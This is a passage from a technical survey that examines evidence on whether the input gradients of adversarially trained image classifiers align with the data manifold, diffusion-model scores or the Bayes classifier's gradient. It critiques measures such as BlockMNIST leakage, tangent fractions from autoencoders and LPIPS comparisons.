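Srinivas and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that robust gradients follow the signal manifold rather than the whole data manifold. I don't think it can distinguish the two. The letter is the same "A" in every image, so slightly altering its pixels gives an image that the dataset could not contain. A gradient on the letter is therefore off the data manifold as well as the signal manifold. The same is true of the null block in BlockMNIST, and Shah and colleagues remark that their results agree with the idea that adversarial training aligns the decision boundary with the data manifold.

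A fairer test would use a distractor that varies, such as a random letter in random handwriting. Changes to the letter's shape would then be tangent to the data manifold. A gradient could follow the manifold and still highlight the letter, whereas Srinivas and colleagues would predict no gradient on the letter.

*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) measures leakage on BlockMNIST with integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one and multiplies the average by the pixel values. Leakage is the length of the resulting vector on the null block.

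| Training | Leakage | Accuracy under Euclidean attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66 | 73.6 |
| With gradient-norm penalty | 3.46 | 83.5 |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 3.32 | 87.5 |
| Adversarial, projected gradient descent | 2.31 | 92.8 |
| With Yang and colleagues' penalty | 2.26 | 85.4 |

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 3.60, for an ordinary network. Projected gradient descent reduced leakage by 37 per cent, much less than the clean pictures in Shah and colleagues' paper suggest. The gradient-norm penalty reduced it by only 5 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness is not enough to suppress leakage.

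Weaknesses in their measure make me cautious about the exact ranking. If black pixels have the value zero, the multiplication hides any leakage into the dark parts of the null block, where traces of digits would be easiest to see. The measure also isn't divided by the corresponding length on the digit, so larger logits alone can raise it. And because it uses logits, it picks up any function $h$ that all the logits share. Yang and colleagues' penalty acts on the gradient of $\log\sum_i e^{f_i}$, which includes the whole of $\nabla h$. Part of the improvement could therefore come from shrinking $h$ and not from making the classifier rely less on the null block.

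### Photographs with object masks

Photographs rarely contain a part that is known to be uninformative. Ships, for example, tend to have water behind them, so the background helps to predict the label. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset with many diverse classes may have no distractor in their sense. If some of the pictures show deep space, that background narrows down the possible labels.

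Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, grouped into ten classes. They added noise to either the object or the background, and recorded the accuracies $a_{fg}$ (noisy object) and $a_{bg}$ (noisy background). With $\bar a$ as the mean of the two, they define relative foreground sensitivity as

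$$\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that mean accuracy. For example, a classifier that is 60 per cent accurate when the object is noisy and 80 per cent accurate when the background is noisy scores 0.33.

Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values of any group, far below ordinary ResNets, and the values were similar for training radii of 1 and 3. This contradicts the simplest interpretation of BlockMNIST, which is that robust networks ignore everything but the object and so should have high values. Replacing the background with plain grey also hurt robust ResNets more than most other networks.

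These networks had a new final layer, fitted to the ten classes, which might have introduced some of the reliance on backgrounds. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) avoids this by testing networks on their original 1,000-class task, with masks for the regions that people judged to be part of the main object. Measured on a similar scale, adversarial training lowered the sensitivity of ResNets to those regions from 0.44 to 0.38, a smaller effect in the same direction.

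Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained against Euclidean attacks and half against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. They first pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy more than in the ordinarily trained network for nine of the ten Euclidean networks, but for only five of the other ten. A ResNet-50 trained with a Euclidean radius of 5 lost 18.9 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 9.7 per cent for the ordinarily trained one. In a second test, with land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, the loss was larger than in the ordinarily trained network for all ten Euclidean networks and six of the others.

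They explain this with a linear model, which a simpler example can illustrate. Suppose an object feature and a background feature both equal the label, $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that uses only the object feature has its boundary at a Euclidean distance of 1 from each input. One that averages both features has its boundary at a distance of 1.41, because an attacker has to change both, so using the background too makes the classifier more robust. If the attack instead limits the change to each feature separately, the distance is 1 in both cases, and using the background gives no advantage unless that feature has a larger scale. This fits the weaker results for the second kind of attack.

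They also gave CIFAR-10 images a slight colour tint correlated with the class. Networks trained on more strongly correlated tints were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same correlation.

The photographs thus contradict the idea that robust networks attend only to the object, but they do not contradict the BlockMNIST result. The null block carries no information, so a network loses nothing by ignoring it, while a background that predicts the label can make a network harder to attack. If a robust network's gradient highlights the water behind a ship, it may correctly show what the classifier uses. Such a gradient would also be compatible with the Bayes classifier, whose gradient covers everything informative in the training distribution, even what people don't regard as part of the object.

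None of these noise tests measured input gradients, and much of the noise was too strong for a gradient to predict its effect. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues compared the object outlines with Grad-CAM maps, which use activations and gradients from a late layer. The overlap was similar across networks whose foreground sensitivity differed widely, so a map centred on the object is poor evidence that the network ignores the background.

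The few direct comparisons of input gradients with meaningful regions disagree. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) shows gradients that fit a lesion better as the training radius rises to 4 and become noisier again at 9, but the comparison is only visual. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) compares saliency maps for bird photographs with records of where people looked. The top 5 per cent of pixels in the two maps overlapped by 33.4 per cent for the ordinary network and by 31.8 to 34.2 per cent for the adversarially trained ones. Unrelated maps would overlap by about 5 per cent, so the ordinary network's overlap was already far above chance, and adversarial training barely changed it.

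## Tangent spaces estimated from autoencoders and adversarial generators

Nobody has a program that draws real photographs from a few known inputs, so researchers have to estimate the tangent space at each photograph. They usually train a network to turn short codes into images, then use its derivatives in place of the missing program's. The calculation is almost the same as for the generated digits of MNIST32, but the estimate is only as accurate as the network's imitation of real images.

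### From a decoder to a projection

The network is either the decoder of an autoencoder or the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN's generator turns random codes into images, and its training continues until a second network can hardly tell them from real ones. A GAN usually has no encoder, so its tangent spaces are easiest to compute at images it generated itself. For an image $x$ and a classifier's gradient $g$ at $x$, the procedure is:

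1. Encode $x$ to get its code $z$, or take the code that generated it.
2. Compute the Jacobian $J$ of the decoder or generator at $z$, which has $d$ rows (one per pixel value) and $k$ columns (one per entry of the code).
3. Factorise it by singular value decomposition, $J=U\Sigma V^\top$, and keep the first $k$ columns of $U$, called $U_k$. They have length 1, are perpendicular to one another, and span the same directions as the columns of $J$.
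4. Project the gradient with $P=U_kU_k^\top$ and compute the tangent fraction $\|Pg\|/\|g\|$.

It is tempting to skip the third step and use $JJ^\top$ as the projection. Suppose a three-pixel image has a two-number code and the Jacobian's columns are $(2,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$. The tangent space is then the plane of the first two pixels, so the correct projection keeps the first two entries of a vector and sets the third to zero. The raw product is

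$$JJ^\top=\begin{pmatrix}5&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector $(1,0,0)$ is already tangent and should not change, but $JJ^\top$ turns it into $(5,1,0)$, which would give a "tangent fraction" of 5.1. The product removes the normal part of a vector, but it also scales the tangent part by the squares of the singular values, here 5.24 in one direction and 0.76 in the other. The decomposition in step 3 replaces both factors with 1.

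When an algorithm takes a gradient step on the code instead of the pixels, the image moves by a multiple of the raw product $JJ^\top g$. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this product to explain how searching through codes filters a noisy gradient, but switches to the orthogonal projection to measure alignment.

The orthogonal projection gives all $k$ directions equal weight, so almost unused entries of the code count as much as the others, as they did for MNIST32, even though their directions may be mostly numerical error.

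The method also needs a lot of storage. Peng and colleagues needed about 30 gigabytes to store the tangent spaces of roughly 2,700 face images, with 64 by 64 pixels per image and codes of 256 numbers, so they restricted that part of their work to 100 people.

### Distance from a reconstruction

Kim and colleagues found a way to do without the Jacobian. They trained a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder whose decoder also receives GAN training, on each of three datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. They then attacked standard and adversarially trained classifiers, passed each adversarial example $x'$ through the VAE-GAN, and measured how far it moved:

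$$d_\pi(x')=\|x'-\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x'))\|_2.$$

The VAE-GAN can output only images on its own manifold, so a large distance suggests that the attack has left it.

On all three datasets, adversarial examples were closer to their reconstructions when the classifier was adversarially trained than when it was trained normally. Training against stronger attacks brought them closer still. The encoder might map an attacked image to a poor code, so Kim and colleagues also searched for the code whose output was nearest to the image, and got the same results.

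This distance, like those Stutz and colleagues measured on FONTS, is not very sensitive to the gradient's direction. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ with tangent fraction $\tau$ moves a point on a flat manifold $\epsilon\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$ away from it. With the average fractions for MNIST32, that is $0.95\epsilon$ for the standard network and $0.73\epsilon$ for the robust one. The tangent fraction more than doubles from the standard network to the robust one, but the distance falls by less than a quarter. Poor reconstructions make the difference even harder to detect. If a clean photograph is 5 units from its own reconstruction, an attack that adds 1 unit at right angles to that error increases the distance only to 5.1.

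Kim and colleagues left out attacks that failed to change the prediction, because the loss gradient there was probably zero. As a result, they compared the classifiers on different images. A robust classifier resists most attacks, so the images that remain are those nearest its decision boundary, and these may be unusual. Random noise of the same length would also have been a better reference than the clean test images they used. A multi-step attack adds up gradients from several points, so its direction is not exactly the gradient at the original image. Still, the effect is hard to attribute to these flaws alone, because it appeared on three datasets and grew with the strength of training.

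### Photographs and medical images

Bordt and colleagues estimated tangent spaces with autoencoders for CIFAR-10, chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia, and photographs of retinas with or without diabetic damage. They replaced each image with its reconstruction, kept the original label, and used the results as a new dataset.

Every image in such a dataset lies exactly on the decoder's surface, but the tangent space is still an estimate because the codes of real images may fill only part of the space of possible codes. The Jacobian's columns then span extra directions as well as the dataset's true tangent directions, which makes the measured fraction too high.

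On average, the gradients of the standard networks had a tangent fraction significantly above the random baseline on every dataset. Adversarial training against Euclidean attacks raised it in every comparison, but the paper gives averages for robust networks only on MNIST32. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, it gives an average of 0.27, against a baseline of 0.22, in connection with a user study that used just 15 images. A tangent direction therefore has about 1.6 times as much squared gradient as a normal one, compared with 11 times on MNIST32. We can't tell from this number alone whether gradients are less aligned on photographs or the autoencoder found the wrong directions.

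Bordt and colleagues give the baseline for the X-rays as 0.20, but a code of 7,168 numbers for an image of 57,344 pixels gives 0.35. The lower figure would be correct for images with three colour channels, so they may have counted each pixel three times. If 0.35 is right, a fraction of 0.3 is below chance, although it would look well above chance against a baseline of 0.20.

Smoothing seems to make gradients more tangent to the data manifold on these larger images. SmoothGrad's noise-averaged gradients had the highest tangent fraction of the four explanation methods on both medical datasets. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that averaging over 50 noisy copies made an ordinary network's gradients more tangent on faces. Unlike comparisons between standard and robust networks, these comparisons keep the classifier's weights fixed.

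Srinivas and colleagues used an autoencoder with a 128-number code for CIFAR-10 images to track how a classifier's sensitivity on and off the manifold changes as robustness increases. At each image, they drew random noise, projected it either onto the estimated tangent space or onto the directions perpendicular to it, and measured how much the resulting perturbation, set to a fixed length, changed the classifier's output.

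Because both kinds of perturbation have the same length, the comparison is closely related to the random baseline. For small perturbations of length $\ell$, the mean squared change in an output with gradient $g$ is

$$\ell^2\,\frac{\|Pg\|^2}{k}\ \text{ on the manifold},\qquad \ell^2\,\frac{\|(I-P)g\|^2}{d-k}\ \text{ off it}.$$

The two are equal when the tangent fraction is $\sqrt{k/d}$, here 0.20. A classifier is therefore more sensitive on the manifold than off it whenever its tangent fraction exceeds this chance value, even if 95 per cent of its squared gradient is off the manifold.

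### Faces

Peng and colleagues made their measurements while studying model inversion attacks, which use a trained classifier to reconstruct recognisable images of the people in its training data. The attacks they studied search through a generator's codes for a face that the classifier assigns to a chosen person. Every image generated during the search has a known code, so its tangent space is easy to compute. At regular intervals, the researchers projected the gradient of the attack's loss onto this space.

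They did this for a VGG16 classifier with a generator that uses 100-number codes, and for a ResNet-18 with StyleGAN, a more powerful generator that uses 512-number codes. The tangent fractions were only slightly above their baselines of 0.09 and 0.06, respectively, and stayed low while the classifier became more confident that the face belonged to the chosen person. Some of these attacks use minus a single logit as their loss, so the measurement is affected by any function that all the logits share, which is a weakness of every logit gradient.

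For real photographs of faces, Peng and colleagues used the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. It compresses a 64 by 64 pixel face to 256 numbers, which gives a baseline of 0.144. Two standard classifiers had average fractions of about 0.15 and 0.18, so the first was practically at chance. The fraction also stayed about the same across versions of a classifier with different test accuracies. That fits the theorem of Bordt and colleagues that good generalisation does not by itself align gradients with the manifold. (Peng and colleagues went on to train classifiers for higher alignment.)

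*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* applies the same measure, again with a StyleGAN generator, to ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using two architectures and two collections of faces. The ordinary networks had average fractions between 0.14 and 0.22, and the adversarially trained ones between 0.39 and 0.51. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. The attacks limit the change to each pixel.

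| Training | Accuracy under attacks of size 0.0005 (%) | Accuracy under attacks of size 0.0025 (%) | Mean tangent fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, radius 0.01 | 92.0 | 89.1 | 0.420 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.031 | 87.7 | 84.8 | 0.393 |
| Negative label smoothing | 78.4 | 6.8 | 0.216 |
| Ordinary | 85.3 | 5.4 | 0.144 |
| On blends of two images | 78.9 | 0.0 | 0.077 |
| Later layers only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.034 |
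| To be easy to fool | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.021 |

This is the best evidence from estimated tangents that robustness and alignment are correlated, because it includes networks both less and more robust than usual. But the relation is not exact. Training with the larger of two radii lowered the fraction on FaceScrub but raised it on CelebA, where both radii were smaller.

The paper gives no chance baseline. If the one that Peng and colleagues calculated for StyleGAN applies, it is about 0.06, and the adversarially trained networks have 15 to 26 per cent of their squared gradient in 0.34 per cent of the directions. That is far above chance, but the other 74 to 85 per cent is off the generator's manifold.

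The last two rows of the table are below that baseline, probably because the tangent directions are smooth. Random noise contains some smooth patterns by accident, while the gradient of a very fragile network may be almost entirely fine detail. But smoothness can also push the fraction above chance, as with blurred noise, and robust gradients are visibly smoother than ordinary ones. So part of the difference between 0.14 and 0.42 may be unrelated to the tangent space at the particular face. Projecting each gradient onto the tangent space of a different face could show how much. If the fraction hardly fell, the measure would mostly be detecting smooth, face-shaped patterns.

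The paper also measured each network's gradients at a different set of images, because each attack follows its own classifier's gradient to different faces. Each average comes from 450 values, covering 15 people, five faces per person and six stages of the attack. The paper warns that the measure depends on the generator, the loss and the course of the attack.

It also shows some of the gradients as heatmaps. They trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face both for the adversarially trained networks and for the network trained with negative label smoothing, a method that makes a classifier overconfident. The latter network is hardly more robust than the ordinary one, and its tangent fraction is 0.216, so only about 5 per cent of its squared gradient is tangent. So a gradient can look like a face even if it is not mostly tangent and the network is not robust.

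### How far to trust the estimates

The number of dimensions is a choice made when designing the decoder, and it sets the baseline:

| Images | Source of the tangent space | $k$ | $d$ | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Srinivas and colleagues) | Autoencoder | 128 | 3,072 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 (Bordt and colleagues) | Autoencoder | 144 | 3,072 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays (Bordt and colleagues) | Autoencoder | 7,168 | 57,344 | 0.35 |
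| Retinas (Bordt and colleagues) | Autoencoder | 6,272 | 150,528 | 0.20 |
| Small faces (Peng and colleagues) | GAN | 100 | 12,288 | 0.09 |
| Small faces (Peng and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion autoencoder | 256 | 12,288 | 0.14 |
| Large faces (Peng and colleagues) | StyleGAN | 512 | 150,528 | 0.06 |

At most one of the values 100, 256 and 512 for $k$ can be the true dimension of the face manifold. If $k$ is too small, some real variation counts as off the manifold. If it is too large, the estimated tangent space includes directions in which real images do not vary. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder can encode photographs of every kind, so some of its 256 directions at a face may lead to images that are not faces. Projecting the same gradients with decoders that have different values of $k$ would show how much the conclusions depend on it.

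A generator can miss tangent directions even when it has the right number of dimensions. If its training images contained few people with glasses, it may be unable to add glasses to a face, and a gradient that highlights glasses would count as off the manifold. A low tangent fraction can therefore come from a flaw in the generator. This matters less when comparing two classifiers with the same generator, unless one of them relies more on features the generator can't produce. Fine texture is a likely example, because short codes tend to lose it and ordinary classifiers may well rely on it more than robust ones do.

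Bordt and colleagues replaced the photographs with reconstructions. This removes the texture that reconstruction loses from the data too, so the classifier and the manifold match, but the result applies to a classifier of slightly blurred pictures. Peng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and kept the real photographs. Their gradient comes from the photograph, but their tangent space comes from its reconstruction, which is a slightly different point. On a curved manifold, the tangent spaces at the two points differ.

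The most serious gap is that few of these estimates come with a test of the tangent directions themselves. A decoder can match the manifold closely in position but not in slope. Suppose the true manifold is the straight line of points $(t,0)$ and a decoder produces $(t,\;0.01\sin 100t)$. The decoder's output is never more than 0.01 from the line, but at $t=0$ its tangent is 45 degrees off. Peng and colleagues conclude that their autoencoder approximates the manifold reliably because its reconstructions closely match the original faces, but that match doesn't show that the tangents are accurate. Srinivas and colleagues come closer to a test by showing what CIFAR-10 images look like after a step in the estimated tangent and normal directions, although this is again a judgement by eye. The exact tangent spaces of MNIST32 are known, so a proper test would be to train a new autoencoder on its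 images and measure the angles between the estimated and exact tangent spaces.

A diffusion model can also estimate tangents, without a code of fixed length. Its denoiser removes the part of the noise that points off the manifold and keeps most of the part that points along it, so the denoiser's Jacobian acts roughly like a projection onto the tangent space. For Gaussian data with standard deviation $s$ in some direction, the ideal denoiser multiplies deviations in that direction by $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. Images from the noisy two-pixel camera have a standard deviation of 0.3 along the diagonal and 0.01 across it, so at $\sigma=0.05$ the factors are 0.97 along the diagonal and 0.04 across it. The number of factors near 1 gives the dimension of the manifold, which is one in this case. This count depends on the chosen noise level. At $\sigma=0.001$ both factors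 are above 0.99 and the manifold appears to have two dimensions, while at $\sigma=3$ both are close to zero and it appears to have none.

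## Diffusion-model scores as reference directions

The denoiser whose Jacobian gives tangent directions also gives the score in one pass through the network. The score is a single direction, so it allows a stricter comparison than a tangent space does. It is harder to determine whether the score is the right vector to compare with a classifier's gradient.

### From a denoiser to a score

Take a clean image $x_0$ and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. The density of the noisy images $x$ is the clean density after blurring:

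$$p_\sigma(x)=\int p(x_0)\,\mathcal N(x;\,x_0,\sigma^2I)\,dx_0.$$

The gradient of the Gaussian with respect to $x$ is the Gaussian itself times $(x_0-x)/\sigma^2$. Differentiating the integral and dividing by $p_\sigma(x)$ therefore gives

$$\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(x)=\int\frac{x_0-x}{\sigma^2}\,p(x_0\mid x)\,dx_0=\frac{\mathbb E[x_0\mid x]-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

*Target Score Matching* (2024) calls the general form of this result the denoising score identity. The expectation is the average of the clean images that could have produced $x$, weighted by their probability given $x$. A network that recovers clean images with the smallest possible mean squared error outputs exactly this average, so its output $D(x,\sigma)$ can replace the expectation. The score is then $(D(x,\sigma) - x)/\sigma^2$, which is the formula that *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) uses. Some diffusion models predict the noise instead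 of the clean image. If their prediction $\hat\varepsilon$ is scaled to variance 1, the score is $-\hat\varepsilon/\sigma$.

The result depends on the noise level $\sigma$, sometimes drastically. Suppose an image is a single pixel, black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and we compute the score at a dark grey of 0.2. With $\sigma=0.2$, the clean pixel was almost certainly black, and the score is $-5.0$, towards black. With $\sigma=0.5$, the average clean pixel given this grey is 0.23, and the score is $+0.13$, towards white. Each score is correct for the density at its noise level. Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* that the learned score approximates the score of the clean data only when the noise is small.

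*TASTE* (2026), which combines a classifier with a diffusion score to detect unusual inputs, reports that score estimates become unstable at the lowest noise levels and carry less information about the data at high ones. It uses step 50 of 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and *TASER* (2026) uses the same step to train classifiers. Under the diffusion model's usual schedule, step 50 corresponds to a noise level of about 0.17 for pixels scaled from −1 to 1.

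Even at a fixed noise level, the reference direction is known only approximately. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compared a learned CIFAR-10 score with the exact score of the blurred training set. At a noise level of 0.01, the average cosine between them was 0.74, an angle of 43 degrees. Across three noise levels up to 0.1, the angles ranged from 22 to 43 degrees. On a dataset of cats and caracals, the cosine was 0.99.

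A diffusion model's learned score has to differ from the exact score of its training set for the model to generate new images, because at low noise the exact score points from a noisy copy straight back to the original training image. We would like to compare classifier gradients with the score of all possible photographs, but nobody has it. If a classifier's gradient had a cosine of 0.7 with a learned score, we couldn't tell how much of the mismatch came from the classifier and how much from the learned score.

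### The comparison with robust classifiers

Srinivas and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to compare the gradients of robust classifiers quantitatively with independent estimates of the score. They obtained these estimates from published diffusion models.

| Images | Diffusion model | Noise level | Classifier gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, main comparison | Without class labels | 0.5 | Sum over all ten logits |
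| CIFAR-10, additional check | With class labels | 0.5 | Logit of the predicted class |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | With class labels | 1.2 | Logit of the predicted class |

For full-size ImageNet photographs, each image was shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and the score came from the same diffusion model as in the last row. That score has 12,288 entries, while the gradient of a classifier that takes the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Comparing the two requires resizing one of them, and shrinking the gradient would remove some of the fine noise that distinguishes ordinary networks from robust ones.

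They measured similarity with LPIPS rather than cosine similarity, and found that it rises with robustness up to a point and then falls. An LPIPS value has no simple geometric meaning, so these results do not give the angle between a gradient and the score.

Srinivas and colleagues chose the two noise levels by eye, picking those where the estimated score looked best, before running any LPIPS comparison. So they did not tune the noise to favour a particular result about robustness. But this choice makes the reference look as much like a good picture as possible, and gradients that look like good pictures will tend to resemble it. To that extent, the measure quantifies a visual judgement and still depends on it.

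The score may look like the object because its formula takes the image itself as input. If a denoiser receives a clean photograph labelled as having noise of level 0.5, it will smooth away detail that could be noise. The score is proportional to the smoothed image minus the original, so it shows the removed detail, mostly edges and texture, with its sign reversed. For Gaussian data, the ideal denoiser removes a share $\sigma^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ of any pattern with standard deviation $s$. At $\sigma=0.5$ it removes 86 per cent of a faint pattern with $s=0.2$ but only 6 per cent of a strong one with $s=2$. At $\sigma=1.2$ the shares are 97 and 26 per cent, so broad shapes also begin to appear in the score.

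Replacing the denoiser with an ordinary blur filter would also produce a map of edges, even though the filter learns nothing from photographs. Comparing classifier gradients with that map would be an easy control to run. If robust gradients resembled the map as closely as they resemble the diffusion score, the LPIPS results would be little evidence that the gradients follow the density of the data. Srinivas and colleagues do not report such a control.

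A clean photograph is also an unusual input for a denoiser set to a high noise level. Noise of level 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 units, so the network is almost never given a clean or nearly clean image when training at that level. The identity still holds for such an input, but the network's estimate may be poor.

### Why a score is not the Bayes classifier's gradient

Srinivas and colleagues would have preferred to compare robust gradients with the gradient of the Bayes classifier. Since that is unavailable, they use the score of the class as a proxy, because both vectors lie on the same data manifold. This connection is weak because two vectors can share a tangent space and still be nearly orthogonal. In 128 dimensions, the tangent space dimension they assume for CIFAR-10, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 in absolute value.

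A two-dimensional example shows how far apart the vectors can be. Let two equally common classes be Gaussian, centred at $+1$ and $-1$ on the first axis, with variance 1 along it. On the second axis both are centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first axis plays the part of the manifold, and the second is a direction in which the data hardly vary. At the point $(0.5,\,0.1)$ the score of the positive class is

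$$\Big(\frac{1-0.5}{1},\;\frac{0-0.1}{0.01}\Big)=(0.5,\,-10).$$

The score of the negative class is $(-1.5,-10)$. The Bayes classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.73, so the gradient of its log-probability is

$$0.27\times\big[(0.5,-10)-(-1.5,-10)\big]\approx(0.54,\,0).$$

The cosine between the Bayes gradient and the score of the positive class is only 0.05. The score points almost entirely back towards the manifold, while the Bayes gradient points along the manifold towards the positive class. An experimenter who used the score as the reference would conclude that a perfect classifier had nearly random gradients.

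Blurring with noise of standard deviation 0.5 raises the variances to 1.25 and 0.26, which weakens the pull towards the manifold much more than the pull along it. The table gives the vectors before and after blurring, with their cosines to the Bayes gradient.

| Vector at $(0.5,\,0.1)$ | No blurring | Cosine | Noise 0.5 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the positive class | $(0.50,\,-10)$ | 0.05 | $(0.40,\,-0.38)$ | 0.72 |
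| Score of all the data | $(-0.04,\,-10)$ | −0.004 | $(-0.10,\,-0.38)$ | −0.24 |
| Class score minus overall score | $(0.54,\,0)$ | 1 | $(0.50,\,0)$ | 1 |

Blurring makes the class score a usable stand-in in this example, which may partly explain why fairly high noise levels give better-looking scores. Blurring does not help the score of all the data, which is the kind used in the main CIFAR-10 comparison. That score points towards regions where images are common, which in this example means slightly away from the positive class.

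The improvement from 0.05 to 0.72 also depends on there being only one thin direction. With 100 thin directions, and a point one standard deviation out in each, the cosine after blurring is 0.10. With 2,944, the number in CIFAR-10 if the manifold has 128 dimensions, it is 0.02, which is about what chance would give. Real photographs may lie closer to the manifold than this, and exactly on it the problem disappears, since the class score at $(0.5,\,0)$ is $(0.5,\,0)$. How much the pull towards the manifold matters for real images therefore depends on how far they lie from it, which nobody has measured well.

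### Dividing by the overall density

Bordt and colleagues derive the same problem in general and propose a remedy. They assume that the density of class $i$ at a point is its density at the nearest point $x_{\mathcal M}$ of the manifold, times a factor $h$ that falls with distance from the manifold:

$$p(x\mid i)=h(\|x-x_{\mathcal M}\|)\;p_{\mathcal M}(x_{\mathcal M}\mid i).$$

Off the manifold, the gradient of $\log h$ can become much larger than anything else in the class score. But $h$ is the same for every class, so it also multiplies the overall density $p(x)$. They therefore propose comparing logit gradients with the gradient of

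$$\log\frac{p(x\mid i)}{p(x)},$$

in which $h$ cancels. What remains depends only on $x_{\mathcal M}$, so the gradient is tangent to the manifold even at points beside it.

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals $p(i\mid x)/p(i)$. Since $p(i)$ does not depend on $x$, the gradient of the ratio's logarithm is the gradient of the Bayes classifier's log-probability. The remedy therefore makes the density account and the Bayes account predict the same vector. Both accounts would be right if robust gradients followed that vector, but if the gradients followed the undivided class score, the classifier would contain density information it does not need for its predictions.

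The Bayes gradient is tangent to the manifold only if the density of every class falls off in the same way away from the manifold. Suppose the negative class in the example has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the second axis instead of 0.1. The Bayes gradient at $(0.5,\,0.1)$ is then about $(0.42,\,-1.58)$, which is mostly perpendicular to the manifold. This makes sense because a point's distance from the axis now helps to identify its class. The same could happen with photographs if, for example, those of one class came from noisier cameras.

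Diffusion models can also be used to estimate the correct classifier gradient. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Ganz and colleagues subtract the score of a model without class labels from the score of a model with them, then use this estimate to train classifiers. They report that with too much noise the difference has little to do with the particular image, and with too little the two scores are almost identical.

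The second half of the trade-off follows from the Bayes formula. In a nearly clean photograph the class is usually obvious, so its probability is close to 1 and the gradient is close to zero. The estimate is then a small difference between two large vectors. In the example without blurring, each score has a length of about 10 and their difference has a length of 0.54, so a 5 per cent error in one score would be about as large as the difference itself. Blurring helps with this too, but the estimate then describes the Bayes classifier for blurred images. Ganz and colleagues explicitly assume that the class probabilities are about the same for the clean and the noisy image.

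### Whether summed logits can stand in for the overall score

How well the summed logit gradients match the overall score depends on the choice of logits, as the two-class example shows. If a perfect classifier's logits are the logs of the two class densities, the summed gradient at $(0.5,\,0.1)$ is $(-1,-20)$, and its cosine with the overall score is 0.999. If its logits are instead the logs of the class probabilities, the summed gradient at the same point is $(-0.92,\,0)$, and the cosine is 0.004. The predictions are identical everywhere because the two sets of logits differ only by a function that is the same for both classes, which softmax cancels.

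Even in the first case, weighting the classes equally distorts the result. At $(1,\,0)$, the centre of the positive class, the overall score is $(-0.24,\,0)$, but the plain sum is $(-2,\,0)$. That sum comes entirely from the class the point is least likely to belong to.

The summation preserves the pull towards the manifold because every class score contains it, which explains the 0.999. A close match between summed gradients and the overall score would therefore mainly show that the logits contain this shared pull. Such a match would support Srinivas and Fleuret's proposal that logits behave like log-densities. It would be weak evidence that the classifier resembles the Bayes classifier, because the shared pull cancels in the gradient of the Bayes classifier's log-probability. The additional check with the predicted class and a class-labelled model has the same problem, because the class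 score also contains the pull.

A better test would compare differences on both sides. For the Bayes classifier,

$$\nabla\log\frac{p(i\mid x)}{p(j\mid x)}=\nabla\log p(x\mid i)-\nabla\log p(x\mid j),$$

so the gradient of the difference between two logits should match the difference between two class scores. Any function shared by the logits cancels on the left, and the pull towards the manifold cancels on the right. The class-labelled diffusion models that Srinivas and colleagues used would be enough to run it.

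### Errors in classifier guidance

There seem to be no published cosines between the input gradients of image classifiers and diffusion scores. The nearest measurements come from classifier guidance, a way of making a diffusion model without class labels generate a chosen class. At each step of the denoising, one adds a classifier's gradient to the model's score:

$$\nabla\log p(x\mid i)=\nabla\log p(i\mid x)+\nabla\log p(x).$$

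The equation is exact if the classifier is the Bayes classifier for noisy images. Errors in guidance therefore come partly from differences between the classifier's gradient and the Bayes classifier's gradient.

In *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured these errors on two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, where they could calculate the exact vectors. A classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss had gradients about 0.19 from the correct ones on average. Adding a loss on the classifier's gradient during training reduced this to 0.05. The sum of the classifier gradient and the learned score had an error of about 0.20 with the ordinary classifier and 0.065 with the one trained using the added loss, so most of the original error came from the classifier rather than the score model.

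These numbers are distances, so they combine errors in length and direction. People often multiply the classifier's gradient by a constant to strengthen the guidance. This doesn't change the gradient's direction, but it raised the error to about 2.7 in Chao and colleagues' experiment. They also averaged the error over a whole region of the plane, including places far from the data, where there is no reason to expect an ordinary classifier to be accurate.

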